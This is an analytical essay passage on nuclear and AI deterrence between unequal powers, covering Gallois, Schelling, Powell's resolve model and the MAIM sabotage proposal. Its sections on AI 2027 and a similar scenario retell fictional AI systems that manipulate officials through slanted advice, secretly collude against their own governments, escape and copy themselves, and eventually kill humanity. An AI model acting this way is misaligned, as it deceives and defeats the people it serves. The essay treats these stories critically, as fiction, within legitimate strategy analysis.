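The United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent even if it built advanced AI first. China has fewer warheads than Russia, but it has its own AI industry, which it could use to automate factories, protect its leaders from manipulation and invent new weapons. The United States would then be too unsure that a first strike would succeed to risk one. China could use that time to better protect its arsenal from attack, which would give it more time, and so on until the pace of invention slowed.

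Russia is in nearly the opposite position, with a huge arsenal but hardly any AI of its own. Unless another country, such as China, gave it chips and advanced models, its weapons would become obsolete while it waited. Pimpale expects Russia to use openly available models several years behind the best, because depending on a foreign supplier would be too dangerous for its armed forces.

According to the essay, deterrence is least likely to work for the smaller nuclear powers. They have few warheads, which a defence could stop more easily, and most of them depend on larger states. Its example is China's influence over North Korea through coal and food. A strong rival could use that kind of dependence to weaken them without a war.

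These verdicts depend heavily on whether a state has its own AI. That seems right over a long period, since a state that cannot discover new ways to hide its weapons will eventually face a rival that can find them. Over a few years, having AI matters less. Even without advanced AI, Russia could hide its missile trucks better, and it could start with thousands of warheads rather than China's hundreds. An old arsenal may therefore protect a state well at first and then fail quickly, even if the number of missiles stays the same.

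The argument about buying time also applies to two superintelligences, with one change. Unlike Russia, the weaker system already has AI, but it may be improving more slowly than its rival. Time helps it only if its deterrent improves faster than the rival's ability to defeat that deterrent, which could happen if the rival's progress slowed as the easier discoveries ran out. The weaker system would not need to catch up in general ability. If progress kept accelerating, waiting would make the weaker system's position worse.

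### What Britain paid to keep up

Britain's Chevaline programme shows how expensive it can be for a weaker power to keep pace with a stronger power's defences. In the 1970s Britain's deterrent was American-made Polaris missiles on four submarines, and the Soviet Union had built interceptors around Moscow. Chevaline gave the missiles toughened warheads and many decoys so that some warheads would get past the interceptors.

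On 31 January 1980 the government put the total cost at about £1,000 million, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The defence secretary, Francis Pym, refused to give yearly figures because they would have indicated the project's timetable. Hansard for 1 March 1983 records that the system had been in service since summer 1982 and that the estimate had not changed. A later answer in Hansard raised it to about £1,030 million.

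The four submarines had 64 launch tubes between them, so the programme cost roughly £16 million per tube. Arms control agreements with the United States limited the Soviet Union to 100 interceptors around Moscow, so the programme cost Britain about £10 million for each interceptor allowed. Because the defence stayed about the same size, Britain had to afford only one improvement rather than win a cost contest with a superpower.

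That was partly luck, because if the Soviet Union had been free to double its defences every few years, Britain might have needed another programme like Chevaline each time. Chevaline took about a decade, twice Pimpale's upper estimate of the time needed to disarm a rival. Britain also had access to American missiles and test sites. A weaker side facing an AI-designed defence could probably afford a programme of this size, but it could not spend ten years on it, and it would need good information about the defence it was trying to beat.

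### Gaps of size, time and discovery

Deterrence works best across a gap in resources, where both sides have equally good AI but one has more money, factories or copies. The weaker side needs only a few of its weapons to survive, so its rival has to stop all of them. Once missiles are in flight, estimates for space defences suggest that the weaker side could withstand a rival with ten times its budget, and perhaps far more. It can withstand a much smaller budget gap if its weapons are in known locations, where the rival can destroy them cheaply before launch.

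A gap in time is harder to bridge, and deterrence can again do so only up to a rough limit. A stable lead of seven months looks manageable if the stronger side needs at least two years to build the weapons it requires. A three-year lead would not be manageable, because the stronger side might finish before its rival had developed the tools to respond. Even seven months could become dangerous if AI began to improve much faster and the weapons no longer took years to build. Judging a deterrent therefore means comparing the lead with building times and checking whether the lead is growing.

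A gap in discovery is the most dangerous kind, and neither budgets nor building times limit it. If the stronger side found a way to see through seawater, for example, it could locate the weaker side's entire submarine fleet, however far the weaker side had caught up in general capability. The chance of such a discovery is unknown. Decades of research have not made the oceans transparent, which is somewhat reassuring, but humans did all of that research, and a superintelligence might find what they missed.

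A superintelligence that reasons better than its rival is likely to open all three gaps eventually, because its discoveries shorten building times and lower costs. The weaker superintelligence would be safest if it lagged in chips or factories but reasoned about as well as its rival, because it could then work out which discoveries were possible and prepare for them. If it was far behind in reasoning, even a larger arsenal and industrial base might not save it, because it could not tell which of its weapons its rival had learned to find.

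## Whether the threat is believed, and how it can be got round

Even if enough weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets, someone still has to decide to fire them. Suppose a large state seizes a province from a small one. The small state could destroy ten of the large state's cities in revenge, but the large state would then destroy the small one completely. The small state's leaders would do better to accept the loss of the province, and the large state's leaders know it. Strategists call this the credibility problem. It is worst for the weaker side, because it has the most to lose by carrying out its threat.

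### Aron against Gallois

The French sociologist Raymond Aron made this objection to Gallois in *Le grand débat* (1963). He complained that Gallois compared the damage from retaliation with the stake but left out the damage the retaliating side would suffer in return. France might do serious damage to the Soviet Union, but it would not survive the reply, so Soviet leaders could reasonably doubt that a French president would give the order. That doubt lowers p in the damage inequality.

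Gallois answered by narrowing the threat. He held that nuclear deterrence covers only a nation's supreme interests and must be entirely national, according to Theatrum Belli's biographical article *29 juin 1911 naissance du général Pierre Marie Gallois*. A government about to lose its country anyway has little left to protect by not firing. Gallois saw no middle ground between a "forced peace" and an apocalyptic nuclear war, so he opposed McNamara's plan for a graduated response. He also questioned whether the Atlantic alliance could go on guaranteeing Europe's security as weapons changed, in *Conséquences stratégiques et politiques de l'existence d'armes de destruction massive* (1962).

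Gallois could also draw on an older French idea, the "equalising power of the atom". Le Rubicon's *Défense européenne vers la fin d'une dissuasion française chimiquement pure* (2024) traces it to an October 1945 article by Admiral Raoul Castex, who wrote that weak nations would have atomic bombs too, and that having fewer would matter little because each was so powerful. But this equalises only the ability to do harm, so it doesn't answer Aron's objection, which was about the willingness to do it.

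In *Raymond Aron*, Krepon quotes a passage from Aron's *Peace and War* (1966) warning that doctrines of limited reprisal make the threat of all-out retaliation less credible. A state that offers a graduated response may encourage its enemy to test how limited that response would be.

Gallois's answer works best when the attacker intends to destroy the country. It is weaker when the attacker destroys only the weapons and spares the cities, because the victim's leaders still have a population to protect. Some strategists would make retaliation automatic, so that the decision is not left to those leaders.

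### Threats that leave something to chance

The American economist Thomas Schelling found a way round the credibility problem. HNN's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his illustration of two quarrelling climbers, roped together near the edge of a crevasse. Neither can believably threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can step closer to the edge, where the ice might give way, and stay there until the other gives in.

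States do the same when they put forces on alert or fight a limited war. Each step makes a nuclear war more likely to start by accident or in confusion, so nobody has to choose one. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 article, models conventional wars in which two states fight over something of limited value and might stumble into a nuclear exchange.

Schelling's threat therefore works only if events really can get out of hand. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* points out that the threat assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. The Watson Institute's *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) summarises an article in which the political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott raise a related problem. Leaders in a crisis still choose whether to escalate, so it is unclear how chance gives them leverage. Pauly and McDermott look for the answer in psychology, including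 how well individual leaders control their emotions.

Two superintelligences might leave much less to chance. They would not panic as people do, and they might keep better control of their weapons. But their systems would react to each other so fast that there would be little time to correct a mistake. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

### How much risk each side will run

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, turned Schelling's idea into a model. He defines a state's resolve, R, as the largest risk of nuclear disaster that it would run in order to win a dispute. Winning is worth w, giving way costs s, and a disaster costs d. If a state can win by running a risk r of disaster, it can expect

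w(1 − r) − dr

Giving way brings −s. The two are equal when the risk is

R = (w + s) / (w + d)

A state will accept more risk if it has more to gain from winning or more to lose from giving way, and less if it would suffer more in a war.

In a simple example, the leaders of the weaker side, B, value everything they have at 100, and a nuclear war would destroy all of it. The stronger side, A, wants to turn B into a dependency. B would lose 50 and A would gain 20. If B retaliated, A would lose 25. For simplicity, A loses nothing by dropping a demand, and B only keeps what it already had by resisting one. A can demand everything at once or a tenth at a time.

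| A's demand | A's resolve | B's resolve | Who gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 44% | 50% | A |
| The first tenth | 7.4% | 5% | B |
| The eighth tenth, after B has given up seven | 7.4% | 7.7% | A |

B can protect its independence against a single large demand but not against the first few small ones. It becomes more willing to fight as it gives things up, because it has less left for a war to destroy. After seven concessions it has 65 left, and A can't push it any further.

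The size of B's arsenal matters more for small disputes than for large ones. A's loss from retaliation only has to exceed 20 to stop the demand for everything, but it has to exceed 38 to protect the first tenth. So a force large enough to prevent conquest can still be too small to prevent bullying, as the Soviet arsenal may have been in 1962.

Missile defence changes the result by making disaster less damaging for A. If it cuts the damage from 25 to 15, A's resolve over the full demand rises to 57%, and B can no longer protect even its independence. Powell concluded that US missile defences, unless extremely effective, would probably make a nuclear strike on the United States more likely, because Washington would press harder in a crisis.

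Real governments have to guess at each other's resolve. Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The side that bids more wins, but both sides run the risk that the loser was willing to bid. In one of his examples, a state with a resolve of 10% thinks there is an even chance that its opponent's resolve is no higher than that. It runs a risk of only about 1.5%, because holding on longer would make victory more likely but not certain.

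### When the stronger side can predict the answer

If both sides know which of them is more resolute, Powell's model produces no crises. The less resolute side knows that if it bid in the auction, it would take on risk and still lose, so it doesn't bid. Better prediction should therefore make crises rarer. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps makes a compatible argument about the AI race, attributing much of the danger to a long period of uncertainty about the technology.

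Better prediction, like better estimates of an arsenal, would expose bluffs but strengthen genuine threats. Suppose half of all weak states would retaliate after an attack and the other half are bluffing. An attacker that cannot tell them apart faces a 50% chance of retaliation from each, which may be enough to protect them all. An attacker that predicts perfectly can safely attack the bluffers, but the others are better protected than before because the attacker knows they would retaliate.

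In the example of A and B, if A could predict B perfectly, it would know that B was determined to defend its independence but unwilling to fight for a tenth of it. Prediction therefore helps the weaker side when its survival is at stake, and the stronger side in almost all other disputes.

It is more dangerous if only the stronger side, A, can predict what the other will do. A might know exactly when B would give way, while B wrongly believes that A will give way first. B would then hold on, and both would run an unnecessary risk. A could avoid this by finding a believable way to show B that A will not give way first.

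A weaker superintelligence could make its threat genuine by adopting a fixed rule for retaliating, and it could let its rival inspect the software. But the rival would also have to check that this software controlled the weapons, and the inspection might help the rival disable them.

The weaker side, B, could also let a random physical process decide whether to launch, like the one that might hide its launchers. A 10% chance of launching after any seizure would exceed A's limit of 7.4%, so it would protect even the first tenth. But 10% is twice the risk B is willing to run for that tenth, so B would have to bind itself in advance and hope A believed B could not back out.

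### Pressure in small steps

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* discusses ways to defeat a nuclear state without attacking its arsenal. The stronger state can build up its leverage and use it to demand one concession at a time, which strategists call salami-slicing.

The essay gives the example of an American attempt to secure Taiwan's independence from China. The United States would use its lead in AI to gradually build overwhelming conventional forces. It would also use sophisticated propaganda to encourage China's elite to believe that a war over Taiwan would end in an embarrassing defeat. Automated attacks, each small enough for the United States to deny, could slow China's industry and military research. Every success would widen the gap between the two countries and make the next demand easier.

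Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, offers one reason to expect restraint in each step. Using more force improves a challenger's chance of winning but also raises the risk of escalation. In his model, the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. A stronger side facing a determined nuclear power would therefore have good reason to use cyberattacks and trade pressure instead of armies.

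The main doubt raised in the essay is that nobody can predict when a demand will become serious enough to provoke a nuclear response. The threshold depends on how leaders see their own survival, on domestic politics and even on personal honour. A leader might absorb great harm without escalating, or react violently to a minor provocation on a sensitive matter. The stronger side would need an AI that could simulate those leaders accurately or manipulate them.

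In the example of A and B, A gains 2 from each tenth, so a step is worth taking only if the risk of disaster is below 7.4%. If A makes each step ten times smaller, it gains only 0.2 per step and the limit falls to about 0.8%. Smaller steps therefore help only if the risk shrinks at least as fast as the gain. The risk may not shrink that fast with an unpredictable leader, who might react violently to almost anything.

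A superintelligence might solve this problem by learning which steps are safe. Suppose that seven of ten possible steps would bring no serious reaction and the other three would start a war. A human government that could not tell them apart would face a 30% risk of war on its first step, while a perfect predictor could take only the seven safe ones. Good prediction is therefore worth more to a side that proceeds by small steps than to one planning a single massive attack, which would provoke any victim.

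The weaker side's best defence is to treat the first demand as the start of a series. If B is convinced that giving up one tenth will lead to losing all ten, it expects to lose 50 by conceding the first demand, and its resolve is 50% instead of 5%. But A can weaken that conviction by waiting years between demands, or by making each one look unrelated to the last.

### Persuading the people who decide

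If the stronger side's AI could persuade the weaker side's leaders to give in, the weaker side's weapons would be useless. The essay predicts that very capable AI will be extremely good at persuasion, with messages tailored to each of millions of people at once. It is less definite about whether this would work on leaders making vital decisions, particularly if they had AI advisers to check the arguments. It tentatively concludes that such persuasion would be very effective against someone without AI advisers, but that leaders who had them could probably resist, because they would trust their own advisers more and those advisers would have the advantage of arguing for the truth.

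That defence relies on loyal advisers. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, describes what could happen if they were disloyal. It is fiction, but the authors wrote it as a serious forecast. They avoid claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Instead, their fictional American system, Agent-5, gains influence by giving officials excellent advice, trading favours and slightly playing down arguments against its own interests. The manipulation comes from an adviser the leaders chose, so they never face a hostile message that they could learn to resist.

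Whole societies may be easier to influence than a few well-protected leaders. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence could help to subvert social cohesion, though it will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A government with a reliable arsenal may still fall because a rival encouraged divisions in its society. It would be hard to prove who was responsible, and a nuclear strike would not repair the damage.

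### Outgrowing the weaker side

The stronger side may not need to pressure or persuade its rival if it can outgrow it, as in the essay's scenario for Russia. Russia's nuclear weapons would still give it influence, but the essay describes that influence as "binary and unreliable". Russia could threaten nuclear war or not, but it would have few lesser ways to get what it wanted.

Growth is the hardest of these methods to deter because it violates no border and presents no single moment for retaliation. A government would have to threaten suicidal retaliation over another country's new factories. AI 2027 describes a similar situation, in which a fictional Russia falls far behind and hints at "strategic countermeasures", with little effect on the two leading powers.

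The method is slow and, according to the essay, would probably fail against China. It is also dangerous, because a declining nuclear power has less to lose and may take greater risks to defend what remains. Under Powell's formula, if B's wealth fell from 100 to 40 and giving way would still cost it 20, its resolve would rise from 20% to 50%. A careful rival might therefore share enough of its growth to keep the weaker side comfortable.

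### The French answers

France has long had to plan for an enemy that might attack in small steps, and one of its answers is to leave its "vital interests" undefined. Macron said in a March 2026 speech that France had deliberately never spelled them out and that its red lines could not be readable. The interests include French territory, both at home and overseas, but extend beyond it. CSIS notes that France now also takes the interests of European allies into account, although it alone decides what is vital. Fayet traces the idea that events abroad could affect these interests to the 1972 White Paper.

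An enemy that knows where the line is can safely go right up to it. If France announced that it would fight over the sixth of ten possible steps, an aggressor could take five and stop. If the line is secret, every step carries some risk. Macron refused to offer European allies a rigid guarantee for a similar reason, saying it would reduce the adversary's uncertainty and lower the threshold for nuclear war.

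Vagueness can also weaken the threat, because a government that has announced no line can decide afterwards that the latest loss was not vital, and its enemy may count on that. In the example, an unclear line protects B only if A thinks taking each tenth carries a risk above 7.4%.

Another French answer is a single nuclear warning, which France would never repeat. Macron described it as a way to show that a conflict had changed its nature, and as a last chance to restore deterrence. Because France says it would give only one, the enemy cannot expect a series of limited exchanges to test France's resolve. The warning also makes Schelling's risk clear to the enemy, which can expect the next strike to be the full one if it continues.

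Neither measure deals with minor attacks, which France leaves to conventional forces. The Ministère des Armées lists support from these forces as a feature of French deterrence. Macron wants European countries to jointly improve their early warning, air defence and long-range conventional missiles so that they can manage a conflict before it reaches the nuclear threshold. CSIS considers even mentioning a threshold a departure from the view of French purists, who insist on a complete break between conventional and nuclear war.

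### Against a faster and more perceptive rival

A superintelligence could test an unclear red line with thousands of small probes. It might interfere with a satellite, cut a cable or delay a shipment, then measure how the other side's forces and officials reacted. Each probe that brought no serious response would help it estimate the risk of the next. It could also compare those reactions with decades of speeches and exercises, and might predict a president's decision better than the president could.

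A stronger superintelligence cannot read a decision that nobody has made. French presidents, for example, may not know what they would do if France lost a distant territory. The best possible prediction is then a probability, so vagueness still deters to some extent. A weaker superintelligence that follows a fixed rule has less protection, because a rival that steals its software can test the rule as often as it likes. The weaker superintelligence would need to keep some real randomness in its decisions.

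The single warning would probably lose more of its effect. A human government needs time to understand a warning and reconsider, but a faster rival could use the same pause to destroy the remaining weapons. A submarine that fires the warning also gives away its position. A rival that has already predicted whether the full strike would follow learns little from the warning. The stronger side could also stop after the warning, wait, and begin again with smaller steps, knowing that France had promised not to issue another.

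The warning might still help against an open invasion by a state whose human leaders make the final decision, since it could frighten them even if their AI advised them to continue. Against slow pressure, conventional forces are more useful. A weaker superintelligence would similarly need ways to respond to a small attack with limited retaliation, so that it would not have to choose between accepting the loss and starting a war.

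### Survival, territory or a share of growth

A minimum deterrent works best when the weaker side's survival is at stake. Powell concludes that small nuclear states could generally deter the United States from trying to overthrow their governments, because the government under attack has far more at stake. The same should hold when one side has weaker AI, provided that some of its weapons would still reach their targets and its decision-makers value their own survival as Powell assumes.

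Territory is harder to protect because its value varies. A government might accept a large risk of war for its capital and almost none for an uninhabited island. The stronger side can begin with the places the weaker side values least. The weaker side can respond only by threatening more damage, improving its conventional forces or persuading the stronger side that the places are linked.

A share of future growth is the least secure of all, because a deterrent cannot prevent economic decline. Here the deterrent is most useful in bargaining. Suppose two superintelligences are dividing future resources worth 100. The stronger has a 90% chance of winning a war for all of them but would lose 10 in the fighting, so it can expect 80 from war. The weaker has a 10% chance of winning and would lose 5, so it can expect 5. Both do better with any peaceful division that gives the weaker side between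 5 and 20.

Here the deterrent secures the weaker side a share without being used. If it could do twice as much damage, the weaker side's maximum share would rise from 20 to 30. But if the damage stayed the same and the stronger side's chance of winning later grew to 99%, the stronger side could expect 89 from fighting and would have reason to take back anything above 11. A weaker side that is falling further behind therefore needs a way to enforce the bargain after its deterrent has weakened.

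### The bargains in AI 2027

AI 2027 describes a fictional method of this kind. In one of its two endings, the stronger American system is Safer-4 and the weaker Chinese one is DeepCent-2. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly offers a deal and admits that it cares nothing for China. Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest, plus a few extra per cent for allowing Safer-4 to overthrow the Chinese government. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the division as closer to a calculation in game theory than to an ordinary negotiation.

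Neither system trusts the other, so they jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce their treaty. Their countries gradually replace their chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1. If either side cheats after replacing 30% of its chips, it has to fight Consensus-1 on those chips as well as its rival. This addresses the problem of a growing gap between the two systems, because the weaker one's share no longer depends on its ability to retaliate.

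In the other ending, a much more capable Agent-5 makes a similar compromise with DeepCent-2 in 2029 because neither wants to fight. Their joint successor later kills almost all of humanity. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), another fictional scenario, an escaped system spreads copies of itself to many countries to strengthen its position, partly in the hope of a deal. According to a reader's comment on the scenario, the final treaty caps that system at 25% of the resources in space and a Chinese system at 50%.

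These stories are not evidence that real systems would bargain this way, and the enforcement method assumes that each side can verify the goals a superintelligence has been built to pursue. The stories do suggest that if a country hands its deterrent to an AI, the deterrent may protect the AI's interests and not the government's. In the first ending, DeepCent-2 gets a share of space because of its strength, but the Chinese government whose weapons and factories provided that strength falls to a coup in 2030.

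## Deterring a rival before the gap opens

A state that expects its deterrent to fail if its rival gets too far ahead could try to prevent that lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed such a strategy, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). If a state tries to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, so a state that expects sabotage has less reason to try.

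A rival might begin its sabotage by secretly spoiling a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. It could then attack data centres openly with cyberweapons, and later bomb them. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think states will tend to behave this way anyway, and they want governments to make the process more predictable. Either side could threaten sabotage, but the threat is most useful to the side that is behind, because the leader can also protect itself by staying ahead.

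### Pre-emption instead of retaliation

Minimum deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state strikes first, at a project that may not have harmed anyone yet. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

| | Minimum deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the threat | An attack on the weaker side | Progress on a rival's AI project |
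| What the weaker side would destroy | Cities, industry or anything else the attacker values | The project itself, at least at first |
| How often it must work | Once, if an attack comes | Every time a rival tries, until a safer arrangement replaces it |

Having to succeed repeatedly is a serious handicap for sabotage. A single failure may be enough to let the rival become dominant, whereas one missile may be enough to deter an attack. If ten acts of sabotage each have a 90% chance of working, there is only a 35% chance that they all do. If ten missiles each have a 10% chance of arriving, there is a 65% chance that at least one does.

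Both calculations assume the attempts are independent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM only has to hold "for some years", until states can agree on something more stable. If there were three attempts in that time instead of ten, the chance that all of them worked would be 73%.

### Delaney's three premises

Delaney divides the argument into three premises and estimates how likely each is to hold if the earlier ones do. He assumes that the United States is ahead and China threatens the sabotage.

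1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three gives about 25%.

The first premise depends on AI speeding up its own development until a small lead becomes decisive, and on China noticing in time. Delaney thinks China could react if this took months or years, but might miss it if it happened much faster. If it happened much more slowly, the United States might never get a decisive lead. His main reason for doubt is nuclear deterrence, because he thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable an arsenal whose command system is isolated from outside networks, and an attempt might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

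The second premise assumes that China would take large risks to protect its sovereignty. The United States could promise not to use its advantage, but once it was dominant, nobody could make it keep the promise. But China might fear American retaliation or hope to catch up by stealing models. Cyberattacks are already common between rivals, while bombing another country's civilian AI industry would be a radical step.

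To support the third premise, Delaney argues that most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving dominance. China might also agree to limit its own AI in return. But the United States could move its AI work into hardened underground sites, or assume China was bluffing, since many of China's past "final warnings" led to little action.

Adding ten percentage points to each of these guesses raises the 25% to 39%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15%. The estimate also leaves out the best outcome for the weaker side, in which the threat alone persuades the United States not to race. Delaney's second premise holds only if attacks cause a delay, so it would count as false in that case even though deterrence had worked. The first two premises together imply a 42% chance of at least six months' delay, whether or not the United States backs down, which also matters to a weaker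 side that only wants time.

### Where to draw the line

Anyone who threatens to sabotage dangerous projects needs some idea of which projects are dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own, as the main red line.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A rival must have to cross it to reach its goal, others must be able to monitor it, and everyone must know where it is. The other four are that the threatening state has the means to act, that it has the will to act, that the harm outweighs the rival's gains, and that the prospect of harm affects the rival's decisions at all.

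MIRI thinks the proposal's main weakness is that it lacks a clear line for states to monitor. A state that waits for fully automated research has almost no time left to act. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because a model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can keep growing after training.

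Part of AI research is already automated. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the large role of AI coding agents may be an early stage of AI improving itself. A leader could expand that role gradually, so that no single step would seem to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Early, limited sabotage could also show a rival where the threshold is.

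The comparison with the power grid only partly answers the objection. A national blackout is obvious, but a foreign government may not be able to tell that a laboratory's AI no longer needs human researchers.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

Even a clear line would be of little use if states could not see who had crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes four difficulties:

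- States can count chips and data centres more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors.
- A breakthrough might come too quickly for intelligence agencies to understand it.
- At least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, many of them at several sites.
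- Spying on a rival's progress can also mean stealing its technology, which could itself start a conflict.

A state could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. In the article's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a race to superintelligence.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has 200 large AI projects, ten of which are real bids for dominance. An intelligence agency identifies nine of the ten but also flags a tenth of the other 190. It raises 28 alarms, 19 of them false, so a state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

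If each side expects the other to attack on suspicion, each has reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information is dangerous but argue that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They think states could reduce the danger by inspecting data centres and verifying where advanced chips are.

MIRI finds it circular to use the threat of sabotage to persuade a rival to accept inspections, because states need the information from those inspections to make the threat work. Minimum deterrence has a large advantage over this approach because a state with survivable weapons can wait to retaliate until it is certain of an attack.

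### When sabotage only causes delay

MIRI also doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but this only slowed both teams' progress.

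Bombing might not work better. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons.

Another difficulty is that a state that gives up its project loses the same thing as one whose project a rival destroys. In symbols, suppose success is worth V and the project costs c. Sabotage has a probability q of stopping it, and also does further harm K whether or not it stops the project. Trying is worthwhile if

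(1 − q)V > c + K

Suppose the project costs 1, success is worth 100 and sabotage does no further harm. The project is worth trying unless sabotage works at least 99% of the time. If sabotage works only 60% of the time, the expected gain after costs is 39, and the further harm has to exceed that to deter the attempt. The saboteur would have to threaten something other than the project, which is deterrence by punishment again. MIRI reaches the same conclusion and considers punishment the more dangerous kind of threat.

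Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. The threat makes a rival spend money protecting its data centres instead of on research, and a rival that ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions. Delaney adds that China could insert hidden flaws into American models, or merely claim to have. The United States might then hesitate to trust its own AI with military work.

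Delaying a rival is most valuable to a side that can use the time to catch up. If China is seven months behind, as Pimpale estimates, delaying American projects by six months would remove most of their lead. But the United States could sabotage Chinese projects in return, and equal delays would leave the lead unchanged.

### The risk of escalation

Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity. The mildest are cyberattacks and secret sabotage, such as paying local criminals to cut cables. Assassinating researchers and launching conventional missile strikes are more severe. The most extreme are nuclear strikes on AI sites and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which could wreck electronics across the United States. He thinks a few of these explosions might set back American AI by years, but most countries would treat them as the start of a nuclear war.

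Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that such threats could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other obsessively without knowing when the critical moment had arrived. Data centres also support the economy and the armed forces, so an attack meant to stop one AI project could look like the start of a general war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that trying to dominate the world is the real aggression. They hope that escalating gradually from minor sabotage would give both sides time to negotiate. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, support part of this reply. They point out that a state usually races because it thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If its rivals think so too, the race is likely to increase the risk of war whether or not anyone endorses sabotage.

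This does not show that MAIM would make war less likely. A minor cyberattack might persuade a rival to negotiate, but it might also persuade the rival to hide its project and speed it up.

### A threat that weakens with time

AI projects are currently easy to sabotage. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and most laboratories have poor security. A powerful state could also block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

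These weaknesses may not last, because the leader could protect its AI. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Once the leader had trained a superintelligence and stored copies in many places, destroying a data centre would no longer destroy the model. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to prevent an attack.

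The reasons for attacking become clearer over the same period. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. The researchers find it hard to imagine a state going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. They think war would become more likely if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly, but by then an attack might be too late.

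Suppose the leader needs 12 months to go from automated research to a superintelligence with copies in many places. If its rival takes five months to notice and four to decide what to do, the rival has three months left to act. If the leader needs only eight months, it finishes a month before the rival has decided.

MIRI therefore wants states to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. States would have to give up or postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI, and the leader would have to accept limits before anyone could prove that its project was dangerous.

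If two superintelligences already exist, the weaker one has missed the best opportunity to deter its rival. It could still try to sabotage the training of its rival's successor, but a more capable system would be guarding that work. The weaker system might act sooner than a human government would, since it would not have to persuade ministers that superintelligence was real. Acting sooner could also make it more likely to attack by mistake.

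### Whether a small nuclear force protects the saboteur

A state without nuclear weapons would take an enormous risk by sabotaging a superpower. A small nuclear force reduces that risk because the superpower has to consider that an invasion or a large attack might provoke a nuclear response. But the superpower could still respond with sabotage of its own, since few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over a damaged data centre.

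Sabotage can in turn protect the weaker side's nuclear force. If the stronger side needs three years to build the sensors and interceptors for a disarming strike, sabotage that delays the work by six months gives the weaker side more time to dig tunnels and build decoys. Sabotage and nuclear deterrence support each other as long as the sabotage stays limited.

But sabotage gives the stronger side a new reason to attack. Suppose the stronger side values conquering the weaker side at one city and would lose an expected three cities to retaliation, so it does not attack. The weaker side then starts to sabotage an AI project that the stronger side values at five cities. If an attack would also end the sabotage, the gain from attacking rises from one city to six. To deter an attack, the weaker side would need to more than double the expected damage from its retaliation. A force large enough to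 deter an unprovoked attack may therefore be too small to deter one after the weaker side starts sabotage.

A secure nuclear force also makes sabotage less necessary. If China is confident that its weapons will still reach American cities, it has less reason to believe Delaney's first premise. The temptation to sabotage is greatest for a state whose deterrent works today but looks likely to fail later.

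Russia could be in that position. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack AI projects because it cannot compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state like Russia might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models.

### Alternatives and positions in 2026

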